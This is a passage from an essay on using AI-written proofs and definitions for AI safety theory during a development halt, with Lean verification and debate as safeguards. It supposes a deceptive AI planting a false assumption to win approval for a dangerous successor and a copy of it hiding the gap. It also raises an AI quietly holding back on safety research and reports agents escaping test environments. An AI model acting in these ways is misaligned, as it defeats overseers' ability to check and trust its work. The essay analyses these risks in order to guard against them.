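AI systems might help with definitions as well as proofs. A model could propose a formula, search for a system that satisfies it but behaves badly, and revise the formula. Each counterexample would be a small theorem that Lean could check, so making proofs easier to produce would also make bad definitions easier to refute. An AI critic might have found in an afternoon some of the faults in proposed definitions of corrigibility that took people years to find.

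Mathematicians have made an informal idea precise through this sort of work before. In the 1930s, "computable" had no exact meaning. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition, and Turing proved that the two definitions picked out the same functions. Other definitions turned out to agree, which helped convince mathematicians that they had captured the informal idea. An AI could look for similar agreement among definitions of corrigibility.

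The Riemann proof offers some evidence that AI can contribute ideas as well as routine steps. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered the work towards a promising setting and Claude made a key suggestion about how to build the argument there. But they could test each of Claude's ideas by whether it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and drop it if it didn't. A definition of safety can't be tested this way, because there is no further theorem to prove that would expose a bad choice.

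Axiom's translation of the Stacks Project is closer to writing definitions, since the agents had to keep thousands of them consistent. But people had already chosen those definitions over two decades. Consistency is also a weaker test than correctness, since even the formula that requires an AI system to hide its faults is consistent.

People could test proposed definitions on cases where they agree about the right answer, such as the system that hides a fault. This would rule out many bad definitions. The test works less well for situations that nobody has imagined, and a theorem about a superintelligent system would have to cover many of those.

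How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work is proving. In the earlier model of research progress, a promising approach that needed 40 years on average had about a 2% chance of success within two years. If AI made all the work ten times faster, the chance would rise to about 20%. But if half of the 40 years would go into finding definitions, and AI made every proof instant without helping with definitions, the chance would rise to only about 5%.

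### When the author of the proof may be unsafe

During a halt, the most capable mathematician available might be an AI system whose safety is in doubt. Mechanical checking handles part of this problem well, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's intentions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's proof-checking kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

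The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof also took precautions against hostile code. Compiling a Lean file can run programs hidden inside it, so they exported the finished proof as inert data and ran the checkers on that. They also rebuilt the archive inside a sandbox and got an identical export. These precautions would be just as useful for proofs from an untrusted system.

Treaty parties could repeat such checks quickly, without access to the AI that found the proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker accepted the exported Riemann proof in about three minutes and another in about 28 minutes.

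None of this protects the definitions or assumptions, where a deceptive AI could leave a gap just as it could in a world model. For instance, to get a dangerous successor approved, it could propose an assumption that holds for current models but not for the successor. If people asked a copy of the same AI to criticise the proposal, the copy might not mention the gap.

How much mechanical checking lowers the risk of resuming depends on which errors were likely to begin with. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a human-written proof contains a serious error and an independent 10% chance that its statement or assumptions fail. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if either happens and that the theorem's own risk figure is negligible. The total risk is then about 2.9%, and a mechanical check that removes every error in the proof lowers it to 2%. The remaining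 risk comes from the statement and assumptions, which Lean can't check, and it could increase if people replaced definitions they understood with ones an AI had written.

An unreadable proof is also harder to apply to a real network, which will probably meet the proof's assumptions only approximately. A mathematician who understands a proof can often see which assumption the conclusion depends on most. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted it would have to ask the AI for a new theorem that explicitly allows for the mismatch.

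### Institutions that hope for timely theory

Some new organisations, including the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hope to produce useful theory before it is too late. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, who helped to develop logical induction at MIRI, are behind the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. If AI models can do most of the proving, such organisations will most need their mathematicians to work on definitions and on whether the assumptions describe real systems.

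The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports outside researchers. It launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from public and private funders, including Anthropic. It supports experiments as well as theory, and its theoretical topics include game theory, learning theory and computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem.

One of those topics, debate, bears directly on whether people can trust an AI's criticism. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than either. Suppose they disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The honest debater asks the other for the totals of the two halves. If the claimed sum is wrong, then either the two totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong. The honest debater then questions a wrong total in the same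 way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used this kind of argument to prove that a debate between ideal players could let a limited judge settle much harder questions than one side's proof would allow. The result could help reviewers find a hidden flaw in a long argument about an AI system. It is less useful for choosing a definition of harm, because that dispute may not end in a fact the judge can look up. It also assumes the honest debater can find the flaw, which may be very hard in a proof with hundreds of thousands of lemmas.

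### Good news or bad news for alignment?

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that it was lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad independence in the world. Claude worked towards a very hard goal for weeks, and there were no reports that it had broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider infers that AI might do the same for safety research, for instance by working through the billions of features inside a neural network. He agrees that the proof is a sign of fast progress but doesn't think it should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

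He has a point about the persistence such work requires, but his evidence about trustworthiness is much weaker. It comes from one project, whose author wanted it to succeed and whose result a computer could check. Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had claimed that the problem was beyond it. By the same reasoning, people might not notice an AI that held back on safety research. Another reader questioned whether long research projects are that different from acting independently. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from their test environments twice in the preceding months.

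The first person to reply to Snider makes the pessimistic case. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. But this person suspects that lasting alignment may be far harder or may not exist, in which case an AI doing alignment research would have nothing to find. The same AI would still be very useful for building more capable AI.

Yudkowsky has a more specific worry. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including the design of better AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Developers can measure whether a new design predicts text better or solves more problems, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether it is safe. If Yudkowsky is right, AI-written research would speed up capabilities more than alignment. *Understanding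 AI* is less sure that the skill will carry over, because a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding.

A halt would change this balance. Researchers could use existing models to write proofs and look for flaws in definitions while nobody trained stronger ones. Even according to the pessimistic reply, a capable mathematical AI would be more valuable if developers stopped pushing capabilities and put massive resources into alignment. But the same models could also design better training methods, which developers could use as soon as the halt ended, so the rules might have to limit how the models are used. The rules would also have to determine who gets access. International Business Times reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. A government that had to rely on definitions from a rival's private model would have good reason to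 distrust them.
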